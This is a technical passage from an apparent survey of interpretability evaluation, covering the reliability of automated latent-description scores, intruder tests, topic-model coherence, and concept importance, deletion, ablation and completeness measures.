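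Averages over many latents were much steadier. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But the differences between types of sparse autoencoder were also small. The largest difference on Pythia was small to medium in simulation and practically disappeared in fuzzing. A slightly higher score for one type on a single draw is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

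Averaging several draws would help with individual latents. If the errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average over k draws as

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For detection, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. The formula cannot be used to calculate a number of draws for simulation because the estimates there are below zero.

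Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the 2024 study but was the least robust to rewording here, though the studies used different models and excerpts. The ICC also depends on how much latents differ from one another, so it can be low even when errors are small if most latents have similar scores. Van der Ben and colleagues call their variance estimates approximate. They tested whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct, but a ranking that changes with every draw can't be a good measure of which latents are coherent.

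### High scores without reading the description

A scorer may also do well for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their descriptions and scores. The activating excerpts were 17 tokens long and usually centred on the token with the strongest activation. The ninth token was therefore almost always marked in these excerpts and almost never marked in the non-activating ones.

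Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, partly by guessing its version. The rule would still score 0.880 if the marks in the non-activating excerpts were placed at random. Another rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on the guess about their positions, scored 0.969.

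Simulation data can have a similar flaw. OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL mix the excerpts that activate a neuron most with random ones, and list the top five first. Predicting activity on every token of those five excerpts and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it couldn't have exploited it. But a correlation over all tokens can be fairly high if the predictor only identifies which excerpts are active, and not which words matter.

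Language models showed little sign of exploiting the ninth-token shortcut. They rarely followed it in the cases where it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 of these for each scorer. Chen also did not show that the flaw changes which latents score highest. With one commercial model as the scorer, the average simulation score of 49 latents fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on ordinary passages, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. This test was small and might have missed a partial change in the ranking.

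A useful control is to shuffle the descriptions so that each latent gets another's. On the ordinary text, this lowered the commercial model's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 0.194 to 0.019, so both were clearly using the descriptions. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best result from a rule that ignores the description. For Neuronpedia, readers would then see 0.979 beside the 0.838 and know that a scorer could have reached 0.838 without understanding anything. Even a score that passes these controls is weak evidence of what the network has learned, since work that Chen cites also found high scores for networks with random weights.

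### Judging the examples directly

The second approach doesn't require a written description of the latent. Paulo and Belrose argue that a latent can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a sentence, as long as people can tell what belongs to it. They answered intruder questions themselves and gave language models the same kind of questions.

The latents came from sparse autoencoders at four layers of SmolLM2, about 14 from each layer. For each question, the researchers randomly picked a decile (one tenth of the latent's activation range) and drew all four activating excerpts from it. The intruder excerpt activated other latents but not this one. A latent's score was the judge's accuracy averaged over deciles, so it covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

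The human judges were 65% accurate overall, but they scored above 80% on a third of the 56 latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 50 questions per latent, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Its scores were mostly lower, which Paulo and Belrose welcome because it suggests that the model is not finding convoluted patterns that people would miss.

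The choice of model matters, though perhaps not much among capable ones. The Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.84 for Claude, 0.83 for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70b. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.64 and an accuracy of only 27%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With 56 latents, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 0.90, so the differences among the better models could easily be due to chance.

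The human side of the comparison is weaker because the judges, Paulo and Belrose, had designed the task and knew what latents tend to look like. They could also remember earlier questions about the same latent, which the models could not. They shuffled the latents to reduce this effect, but experience may still explain part of their lead over Claude. In a smaller comparison of 40 latents, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had correlations of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. Judges from outside the project might agree with Claude more or less than either of them did.

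### Are latents on or off?

To test whether latents are simply on or off, Paulo and Belrose also took some intruders from a different decile of the same latent. If latents were on or off and had a single meaning, the accuracy of the judge, Llama 3.1 70b, would have been near 20% for every pair of deciles, whichever decile supplied the intruder. Instead, it was 51% in one direction and about 13% in the other. If a latent measured a degree, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than nearby ones, but swapping which decile supplied the intruder shouldn't change the accuracy.

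Accuracy was far above 20% for many pairs, which is evidence against the view that most latents are switches with one meaning. The large difference between the two directions doesn't fit a simple scale either. Weak activations still carry some information, though. With ordinary intruders, which don't activate the latent at all, accuracy in the lowest decile was well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable latents. Both treating a latent as "on" whenever it is above zero and describing it only by its strongest excerpts therefore lose information.

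### Embedding scores

A cheaper judge is an embedding model, a small network that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Paulo and Belrose take N activating excerpts with vectors eᵢ⁺ and N non-activating ones with vectors eᵢ⁻. They add one further excerpt of each kind, q⁺ and q⁻, and compute how much closer each is to its own group:

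Δ₊ = (1/N) [Σ cos(q⁺, eᵢ⁺) − Σ cos(q⁺, eᵢ⁻)]

Δ₋ = (1/N) [Σ cos(q⁻, eᵢ⁻) − Σ cos(q⁻, eᵢ⁺)]

If q⁺ has cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with two activating excerpts, and 0.3 and 0.2 with two non-activating excerpts, then Δ₊ = (1.1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.3. The positive value means q⁺ is closer to the activating excerpts, as expected for a coherent latent. Repeating this with different excerpts gives the values used to compute an AUROC.

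These scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder accuracy, compared with Claude's 0.84 on the same latents. The main problem is probably that the embedding represents the whole excerpt. A latent may activate on one word while the other 31 tokens are about anything, and an embedding model is unlikely to interpret the marks that show which word matters. The model was also very small, with 22 million parameters, but size may not be the main obstacle. In the 2024 study, which used the description itself as the query, replacing a 400-million-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve the scores.

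Judging the examples directly isn't always better than using a description. On these 56 latents, fuzzing correlated with human intruder accuracy at 0.69 and detection at 0.50, so both did at least as well as the embedding score. The version of the embedding score that uses descriptions costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, so embeddings may still be good enough for a rough first sort.

### How topic models outgrew their automatic score

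Topic modelling switched to automatic coherence scores years earlier. The standard one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large collection of text. For words w and v it is

NPMI = log[P(w, v) / (P(w)P(v))] / −log P(w, v)

where P(w) is the probability that a short window of text contains w and P(w, v) the probability that it contains both words. The value is 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that only ever occur together. If each word is in 1% of windows and both are in 0.1%, it is 1/3. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

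Researchers trusted NPMI because a 2014 study found that it agreed with human judgments. That study used classical topic models, but researchers later applied the score to neural ones. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed forty papers on neural topic models in 2021 and found that none had checked coherence systematically with people. In their own comparison, one neural model clearly scored highest on NPMI, but whether people preferred that model or a classical one depended on the question they were asked.

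Across individual topics, automatic scores correlated positively with human scores, generally between 0.3 and 0.5. To test whether this was enough to choose between models, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the same pool and treated them as the output of two models. Even with the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences between the sets did not appear in the human results.

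NPMI gave higher scores to topics full of specialised words that often occur together. A topic of abbreviations from stock market tables, such as "otc" and "qtr", had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average human rating of only 1.6 out of 3. Another topic, with words like "city", "mayor" and "governor", had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet everyone found the intruder word. Some of the disagreement between NPMI and human judgements came from people who did not know the specialised words, but even after the researchers excluded those people's answers, the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

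Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, recruited philosophy students to judge topics from philosophy of science journals. Of the six topic-modeling methods tested, Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence, but students were least accurate on its topics in the intruder test, at 69%. They were most accurate on BERTopic's topics, at 90%, although it had the second-lowest coherence. The coherence score, like NPMI, depends on which words occur together. Only five students judged each topic and the confidence intervals were wide, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. Intruders were less similar to the topic words for some methods than for others, but adjusting for this did not change the ranking.

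Language models use far more of the information in a text than a count of neighbouring words does, so they won't necessarily fail in the same way. But the evidence for Claude as a judge has the same gap as the evidence for NPMI. It comes from 56 latents in sparse autoencoders that were all trained by the same method on one small model. If Claude underrates some kinds of latent more than others, a dictionary with many of that kind will look worse than it is, even though the correlation within each dictionary is high. Anyone who uses such a judge to compare new types of dictionary should have people check a random sample of latents from each.

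## Measuring importance by removing and adding concepts

Researchers test whether a network's output depends on a concept by changing the concept's score and observing how the output changes. They quantify this change in several ways and use separate tests to check whether the resulting numbers rank the concepts correctly.

### Five ways to compute importance

Fel and colleagues put the main methods into one notation. An image has concept scores u = (u₁, …, uₖ), which combine with the concept vectors V to give the rebuilt activation uVᵀ. The rest of the network, g, turns this activation into an output, usually a class's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability. Each method measures the importance of concept i by how g(uVᵀ) depends on uᵢ. Any part of the original activation that the concepts don't capture is missing from uVᵀ, so none of the methods can give it any importance.

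TCAV uses the directional derivative, which is how fast the logit rises as the concept's score increases:

Dᵢ = ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which the derivative of the class score in the concept's direction is positive. This derivative doesn't depend directly on how much of the concept the image contains, so it can be largest for a concept that is absent. It also describes only the effect of tiny changes, whereas removing a concept is a big change. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues add that neural networks have noisy gradients and that the derivative becomes noisier the further the layer is from the output.

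Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the concept's score:

GIᵢ = uᵢ × ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ

An absent concept now gets zero importance, but the gradient is still computed at a single point. If the logit stops rising once a concept's score passes 1, then at a score of 2 the gradient and the importance are both zero, even though removing the concept would undo the whole rise.

Occlusion removes the concept and measures the drop:

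Oᵢ = g(uVᵀ) − g(uVᵀ with uᵢ set to 0)

This catches the case where the logit has levelled off. But it removes only one concept at a time, so it misses effects that appear only when several are removed together.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline u′, usually all zeros, to the actual scores:

IGᵢ = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂uᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at the scores u′ + α(u − u′)

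Fel and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 points. The results add up to the difference between the output at u and the output at the baseline, but they depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of zero, all the concepts shrink in the same proportion along the path, so it never includes a point where one concept is removed and the others are intact.

CRAFT uses the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies every concept score by its own random number mⱼ between 0 and 1, many times over, and examines how the output varies:

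Sᵢ = E[Var(g | all mⱼ except mᵢ)] / Var(g)

To get the numerator, one fixes the random numbers of all the other concepts, lets only mᵢ vary, measures the variance of the output and averages this over many settings of the others. The index therefore includes the concept's interactions with other concepts. But a variance has no sign, so the index can't show whether a concept raises the logit or lowers it. (Shapley values, another option, average a concept's effect over all the orders in which one could add the concepts.)

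Suppose the logit is 3u₁ + 2u₂ − u₃ and an image has the scores u = (1, 2, 1). The logit is then 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, and the methods give these importances:

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Sobol index | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The derivative ranks concept 1 first because one more unit of it would raise the logit the most. Concept 2 contributes more to this image, however, because the image contains twice as much of it as of concept 1. The Sobol index ranks the concepts correctly here, but if concept 3 had a weight of −5 instead of −1, it would have the highest index even though removing it would raise the logit.

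TCAV can't rank the concepts in this example beyond dividing them into helpful and harmful. When the logit is a weighted sum, its derivative along each concept is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is 100% for concepts 1 and 2 and 0% for concept 3. ACE avoids this problem by working at an earlier layer.

All the methods except the TCAV fraction give a score for a single image. Averaging these scores over a class can hide differences between images, so Fel and colleagues also count how often each concept is the most important one in an image and how often the network classifies those images correctly. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90% of images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly.

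### ACE's adding and removing experiment

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's ranking by editing pictures. They defined the smallest sufficient concepts as the smallest set that is enough for the network to predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts as the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. Finding these sets exactly would mean trying every combination, and 25 concepts have 53,130 subsets of size five alone. The researchers took the concepts in order of their TCAV scores instead:

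1. Pick 1,000 random validation images from the 100 classes that ACE had analysed.
2. Cut each image into segments at several resolutions, and assign each segment to the concept whose examples lie nearest to it in activation space.
3. Remove the segments of the most important concept, then those of the next, and so on. In the second version of the experiment, add them in the same order.
4. Record the network's accuracy after each step.

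Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Adding only the top five brought accuracy "within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means at least 80% of it. For comparison, the researchers also removed and added concepts in random order and in reverse order.

A random order controls for the number of concepts but not for the area of the picture they cover. If the concepts with the highest TCAV scores tend to be the largest, removing them would harm the model's performance more than removing random ones, even if only area mattered.

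In another experiment, the researchers placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 such images per class. The network classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time. Patches of zebra skin were enough for the network to predict "zebra", and basketball jerseys were enough for "basketball" without a ball, a court or a whole player. For these classes, the network doesn't need the parts to be in their usual arrangement.

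### Deletion and insertion in concept space

Fel and colleagues moved the test from the pixels to the concept scores, so it no longer depends on cutting up the picture. They use three measures:

- C-Deletion sets the concept scores to zero one after another, starting with the most important, and records the output each time. The result is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better.
- C-Insertion starts with all the scores at zero and restores them, the most important first. Higher is better.
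- C-μFidelity removes random sets of concepts and checks whether the importances predict the drop in output.

If φᵢ is the importance of concept i and S is a random set containing a fixed number of concepts, C-μFidelity is the correlation, over many such sets, between

Σ φᵢ (over the concepts in S) and g(uVᵀ) − g(uVᵀ with the scores in S set to 0)

In the invented example, deletion by contribution removes concept 2, then 1, then 3, and the logit goes from 6 to 2, −1 and 0. Deletion by gradient removes concept 1 first, and the logit goes from 6 to 3, −1 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the areas under the curves are 4 and 5, so the order by contribution does better. It also does better on insertion, where the logit goes from 0 to 4, 7 and 6, compared with 0 to 3, 7 and 6 for the order by gradient. For sets of one concept, C-μFidelity is 1 for the contributions and 0.91 for the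 gradients.

Deleting concepts from largest contribution to smallest gives the smallest possible area here, because it makes the logit as low as possible at every step. The logit is a sum, so after any deletions it equals 6 minus the contributions of the deleted concepts. It is therefore lowest after one deletion if the concept with the largest contribution is deleted, lowest after two if the two with the largest contributions are deleted, and so on.

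Fel and colleagues prove this for the penultimate layer of any classifier, where only a linear step remains before the logits. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero all equal the concept's contribution, which is its score times the inner product of its vector with the class weights. RISE averages the output over random masks that leave concept i intact. This gives half the total plus half the concept's contribution, or 4.5, 5 and 2.5 in the example. Because these values rise linearly with the contributions, they preserve the order of the concepts and give a C-μFidelity of 1. All four methods are therefore optimal on all three measures. The Sobol index is not, because it squares the contributions, which removes their sign and makes the relation nonlinear. Its C-μFidelity in the example is 0.96.

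The guarantee covers the logit of one class, not the prediction. Suppose one concept in a photograph adds 5 points to "beagle" and 6 to "English foxhound", while a second adds 2 to "beagle" and none to "English foxhound". The network predicts "beagle" by 7 to 6. Removing the first concept, which contributes more to the "beagle" logit, leaves "beagle" ahead by 2 to 0, but removing the second changes the prediction to "English foxhound" by 6 to 5.

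*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) explains the margin, the difference between the logits of two classes, instead of a single logit. It applies integrated gradients to the margin, so the sign of a concept's importance shows which class the concept favours. In a ResNet50 with ten NMF concepts drawn from images of beagles, one concept strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for "beagle" but mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart, because it seemed to be evidence for both. A user trying to understand why the network confuses the two breeds would not learn this from a list of the concepts important for "beagle".

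### When one concept can stand in for another

Fel and colleagues also ran their measures at four depths of a ResNet50. All three measures, averaged over eight methods of computing importance, were better at layers closer to the output. The optimality proof doesn't apply at the earlier layers, because the remaining layers are not linear and a concept's effect can depend on which other concepts are present.

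A network might recognise a police van by either its logo or its lettering. In the simplest case, the output is max(u₁, u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the scores for the two concepts and both equal 1. Removing either concept alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each an importance of 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so the output depends entirely on these two concepts, but removing them one at a time doesn't reveal this.

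Gradients do little better. If u₁ is 1.01 and u₂ is 1, the gradient is 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second, and integrated gradients also assign all the importance to the first, even though the scores differ by only 0.01. When both scores are 1, the Sobol index is 0.6 for each concept, because computing it involves weakening the concepts together as well as separately. This supports CRAFT's choice at earlier layers.

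Adding a minor third concept shows where the proof fails. Let the output be max(u₁, u₂) + 0.1u₃, with all three scores at 1. Deleting concept 3 gives the lowest possible output after one deletion, 1.0. Deleting concepts 1 and 2 gives the lowest after two, 0.1. No single order achieves both. Occlusion ranks concept 3 first, so the output goes 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0. Deleting concepts 1 and 2 first gives 1.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0, which has a smaller area under the curve.

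The opposite problem arises when the output requires both concepts. If the output is min(u₁, u₂), removing either concept lowers it from 1 to 0, so occlusion assigns each one an importance equal to the full output. A small drop after a single removal therefore doesn't prove that a concept is unimportant, and large drops can't simply be added up. Removing concepts in groups helps, but the number of possible groups doubles with every concept added to the dictionary.

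### What counts as removing a concept

Every measurement described so far depends on being able to remove a concept. Kumar and Ahuja argue that nobody knows how to do this properly, and they compare how existing methods attempt it. Besides ACE and CRAFT, they compare CDISCO, MCD and HU-MCD. CDISCO finds concept vectors with a matrix factorization related to PCA. MCD represents a concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD is a later version of MCD that uses an image segmentation model.

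| Method | Where the concept is removed | Replacement | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Grey | Class accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Grey | Number of classes losing over 80% of accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Network weights | Zero | Class accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Inpainting | Class accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Masking | Class accuracy |
| CRAFT | Concept scores | Zero | Class logit |

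The first objection is that replacing a concept with a baseline value, such as grey or zero, is not guaranteed to delete it completely and leave the others untouched. For example, a grey patch in the shape of a wheel still shows where the wheel was. In concept space, the problem arises because concept vectors overlap.

In the St Bernard example from earlier, the activation was (4, 3, 3), which is twice the grass vector (2, 0, 1) plus the head vector (0, 3, 1), and the class score used the weights 1, 1 and −2. Setting the head's concept score to zero leaves (4, 0, 2), and the class score falls from 1 to 0. Another way to remove the head is to subtract everything in the activation that points in its direction. Because grass points slightly the same way, this also removes some of the grass, leaving (4, −0.6, 1.8) and a class score of −0.2. The head therefore contributed 1 point by the first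 definition and 1.2 by the second, and we can't tell from the network which definition is right.

The second objection is that the altered input or activation may be unlike any that occurs in practice. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so no photograph could produce the −0.6. Training did not prepare the network for such values, so a large drop in the output may reflect the strangeness of the activation instead of the importance of the concept. The test can also understate a concept's importance. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide that it depended on undesirable features.

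This problem seems to affect insertion less than deletion. A strange input can easily cause a wrong prediction, but it would rarely produce the correct class out of 1,000 by accident. ACE's stitched images look nothing like photographs, yet the network still recognised many of them, which is good evidence that those concepts were sufficient. The 80% misclassified after removal is weaker evidence that the concepts were necessary, since large grey areas might have caused errors anyway.

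Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and use a linear surrogate instead. Others have tried to repair the tests.

### Better replacements and fairer comparisons

One repair is to replace zero with something more typical. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies components of language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary value as far as the model is concerned, and lists alternatives:

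- Mean ablation uses the average value over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the value from a different input.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm to the model's performance.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on units that respond to grammar in seven language models. In five models, they caused almost the same pattern of damage, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999, but the correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the five models that agreed, the average activation was close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same. In GPT-2, the averages were often far from zero. The high correlations therefore don't show that the choice of replacement is unimportant when the two values differ.

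By the same reasoning, zero is probably a less artificial value for sparse autoencoder latents than for NMF concepts. A latent is zero on most inputs, whereas an NMF concept found in images of one class may be present to some degree in nearly all of those images.

Mean ablation also tests something different from zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of an attention head, a component of a language model, into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example with the logit 3u₁ + 2u₂ − u₃, suppose concept 2 has a score of 2 in every image of the class. Replacing it with its mean changes nothing, although it contributes 4 of the 6 points. Mean ablation is therefore suited to testing why the network treats two images of the class differently, but not what the class score consists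 of. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because, in preliminary tests, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats the results only as evidence of what happens under complete removal.

Each resampled value is realistic on its own, but the combination may not be. For example, giving a dog's body the head score of a fire engine still produces an odd activation. Averaging over all plausible values would be more accurate, as Kumar and Ahuja note, but it requires knowing how the values occur together and takes a lot of computation.

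When a concept's pixels are removed, inpainting fills the hole with plausible content, which keeps the picture realistic. But this can put the concept back, because the most plausible filling for a wheel-shaped hole in a car is another wheel. Masking, as in HU-MCD, simulates running the network on an irregularly shaped picture that leaves out the removed region. This avoids invented content but requires changes to the network's architecture, so it doesn't work for every model.

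The other kind of repair keeps the imperfect removal method but also applies it to random concepts for comparison. If removing the top concepts does more damage than removing random ones, the difference can't come from the method of removal alone. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes this comparison on a concept bottleneck model, a network built so that its predictions pass through a layer of concepts. These concepts are not discovered ones, but the same reasoning applies. The model had an accuracy of 76.46% on a dataset of bird photographs. Removing the most important concepts lowered it to 7.58%, and removing random concepts lowered it to 27.24%, so about 70% of the loss did not depend on choosing the most important concepts.

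Similarly, in the grammar study, mean-ablating the units selected for grammar lowered performance by 7.88% on average, while mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%. The first figure alone would greatly exaggerate how special the selected units are.

Random removals need to be the right size as well as the right number. One strong concept may account for a larger part of the activation than ten weak ones, and removing more of the activation does more damage whatever it represents. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) controls for this when removing latents from a language model. It adds random latents to the comparison set until the vector they contribute is about as long as the one contributed by the latents under test:

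| ‖random part‖ − ‖tested part‖ | ≤ τ × ‖tested part‖

where τ is a small tolerance. The two removals then take away about the same amount of activation and differ in which latents they take. This would also have helped with ACE, where the equivalent would be to match the area of the segments. Matching the length doesn't make two altered activations equally strange, so some of the second objection remains.

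### Recent deletion and insertion results

Visser and colleagues compared their ranking with others on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, removing two concepts each time. The top concepts in their ranking moved the margin in the predicted direction more than random concepts did. They also moved it more than concepts chosen for their importance to a single class, especially among those favouring the other class. For this comparison, the researchers subtracted the concepts' directions from the original activation, which doesn't guarantee that the ranking will do well. Setting concept scores to zero would have guaranteed it, because the concepts came from the penultimate layer. The effects had the same order and direction under both kinds of removal, but Visser and colleagues advise caution about their exact size, since NMF rebuilds the activations imperfectly.

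*FACE* goes a step further back and changes how the concepts are found. Ordinary NMF may spend concepts on patterns that vary a lot but hardly affect the prediction. FACE, the method that the paper introduces, adds a term for the prediction and minimises

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × KL(p‖q)

Here p and q are the class probabilities that the network computes from the real and rebuilt activations, respectively. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q) over the classes, which is zero when p and q are identical. The constant λ sets how much weight the prediction gets.

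The paper compares FACE with CRAFT and ICE, an earlier NMF method, using 25 concepts per class. The table gives the insertion score and then the deletion score for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). The deletion score here is the area over the accuracy curve instead of the area under the logit curve, so higher is better for both scores.

| Images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
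|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.908 / 0.484 | 0.932 / 0.752 | 0.969 / 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.883 / 0.632 | 0.861 / 0.691 | 0.971 / 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.910 / 0.365 | 0.953 / 0.604 | 0.971 / 0.635 |

FACE ranks first in every comparison, including those on a second network. Its gain on the deletion test is large on ImageNet and COCO but small on CelebA, where the network has only four output classes.

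The insertion scores partly reflect FACE's training objective, in which the extra term is meant to preserve predictions in the reconstruction. Once all the concepts are back, the accuracy is that of the full reconstruction. For the COCO class "train", the network classified all the original images correctly, but CRAFT's reconstructed activations led to the right class only 40% of the time, compared with 100% for FACE's. Such a low final accuracy lowers the whole insertion curve, however well CRAFT ranked its concepts. It can't explain the deletion scores, because starting from a lower accuracy increases the area over the curve, which would have helped CRAFT.

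Deletion has a different bias when the dictionaries differ. It favors dictionaries that concentrate importance in a few concepts. Suppose two dictionaries each account for a logit of 6 with three concepts. In one, the concepts contribute 6, 0 and 0, so deleting them one at a time gives logits of 6, 0, 0 and 0. In the other, they contribute 2 each, and the logits are 6, 4, 2 and 0. Both rankings are perfect, but the first dictionary scores much better. FACE's importances were more concentrated than those of the other methods, so its steeper curve doesn't by itself show that it describes the network more accurately.

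On ImageNet and COCO, giving the prediction a small weight λ of about 10⁻⁵ improved both scores, while values of 1,000 or more made them fall sharply. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people understand the resulting concepts. For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, ICE the forehead and FACE other facial features. The paper takes this as a sign that the network relies on faces more than hair, but the curves only measure the importance of the directions, and the label "facial features" comes from people looking at the crops.

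Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, applied similar tests to a dictionary that several vision models share. Their sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations of three models, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, from one common dictionary plus a private one for each model. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, replaced the activations with the rebuilt ones and ranked the concepts by their contribution to the logit of the correct class. They then kept or removed the top k concepts and computed

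Suff@k = average of (ℓ_full − ℓ_keep) / |ℓ_full|

Comp@k = average of (ℓ_full − ℓ_remove) / |ℓ_full|

where ℓ_full is the logit with the whole dictionary, ℓ_keep the logit with only the top k concepts and ℓ_remove the logit without them. A low Suff@k means the top concepts are nearly sufficient, and a high Comp@k means a lot depends on them. In the example with contributions 3, 4 and −1, keeping the top two concepts gives a logit of 7 and removing them gives −1. Suff@2 is (6 − 7)/6 = −0.17 and Comp@2 is (6 + 1)/6 = 1.17. Zhu and Luo's results also went outside the range from 0 to 1 at times.

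The two values in the example add up to 1 because, when the logit is a weighted sum of the concept scores, the other concepts must supply whatever the kept ones don't. Apart from the classifier's constant term, Suff@k and Comp@k are then the same measurement, so good results on both shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. The ranking by contribution is also optimal here, for the same reason as in the penultimate layer, so the test could hardly have shown the ranking to be wrong.

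The predicted classes are more informative. With only the top ten shared concepts, the classifier predicted the same class as with the full dictionary for 62–88% of images, depending on the model. With those ten removed, it still did so for 26–48%. The top ten were therefore often enough to reproduce the full dictionary's prediction, but sometimes the remaining concepts were enough without them. This redundancy makes it hard to establish that a concept is necessary. The learned concepts also did better than a control dictionary of random orthogonal directions.

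Zhu and Luo compare every result with the prediction from the dictionary's reconstruction, not from the original activations. The reconstruction explained only about 60% of the variance in the activations. Anything a model relies on in the other 40% is missing from ℓ_full, ℓ_keep and ℓ_remove alike, so its absence would not lower the scores. The researchers also trained the classifier themselves, on top of the models. The percentages therefore measure how much of the dictionary's prediction depends on ten concepts, not how much of the models' own information the dictionary has captured.

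## The completeness score and ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues proposed the completeness score in 2019 to find out how much of the original network's performance the concepts account for. It measures how accurately the network can still classify inputs from their concept scores alone.

### Rebuilding a prediction from concept scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run an input through the network up to the chosen layer and compute its concept scores.
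2. Use a trained map, g, to turn the concept scores back into an activation for that layer.
3. Feed this activation to the remaining layers, h, which stay exactly as they were.
4. Do this for a whole validation set and count how often the predicted class is correct.

(The letters are Yeh and colleagues' own. In the earlier formulas for importance, g stood for the remaining layers.)

The completeness score η compares the resulting accuracy with the network's normal one:

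η = (a_concepts − a_chance) / (a_model − a_chance)

Here a_model is the network's accuracy on its real activations, a_chance is the accuracy of random predictions, and a_concepts is the best accuracy any g can reach from the concept scores. A completeness score of 1 means the concepts predict the labels as well as the full activations do, and 0 means they predict no better than guessing.

For g, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network with 500 hidden units. If training doesn't find the best g, η comes out too low. Kumar and Ahuja object that such a g is too complex for a person to follow. Because Yeh and colleagues kept h instead of training a new network to go straight from concept scores to labels, the score still depends on the network they want to explain. Keeping h also leaves much less to train.

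In one experiment, they applied the score to a four-layer network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network had an accuracy of 0.9, and guessing between two classes gives 0.5. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, so the accuracy recovered from them was

a_concepts = 0.5 + 0.97 × (0.9 − 0.5) ≈ 0.89

Yeh and colleagues compute a separate score for each concept in each part of an input, and here a part is ten consecutive words. Even if the parts didn't overlap, a 400-word review would have 40 of them, and four concepts would produce 160 scores. The map g therefore receives information about where in the review each concept occurs, which a user looking at four lists of typical phrases does not.

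The 0.97 is also not the result of an independent test, because the search for concepts was designed to make completeness high. It adjusts the concept vectors and g together to maximise the log-probability of the correct label, plus the term

R = λ₁ × (similarity of each concept vector to its nearest parts) − λ₂ × (similarity between different concept vectors)

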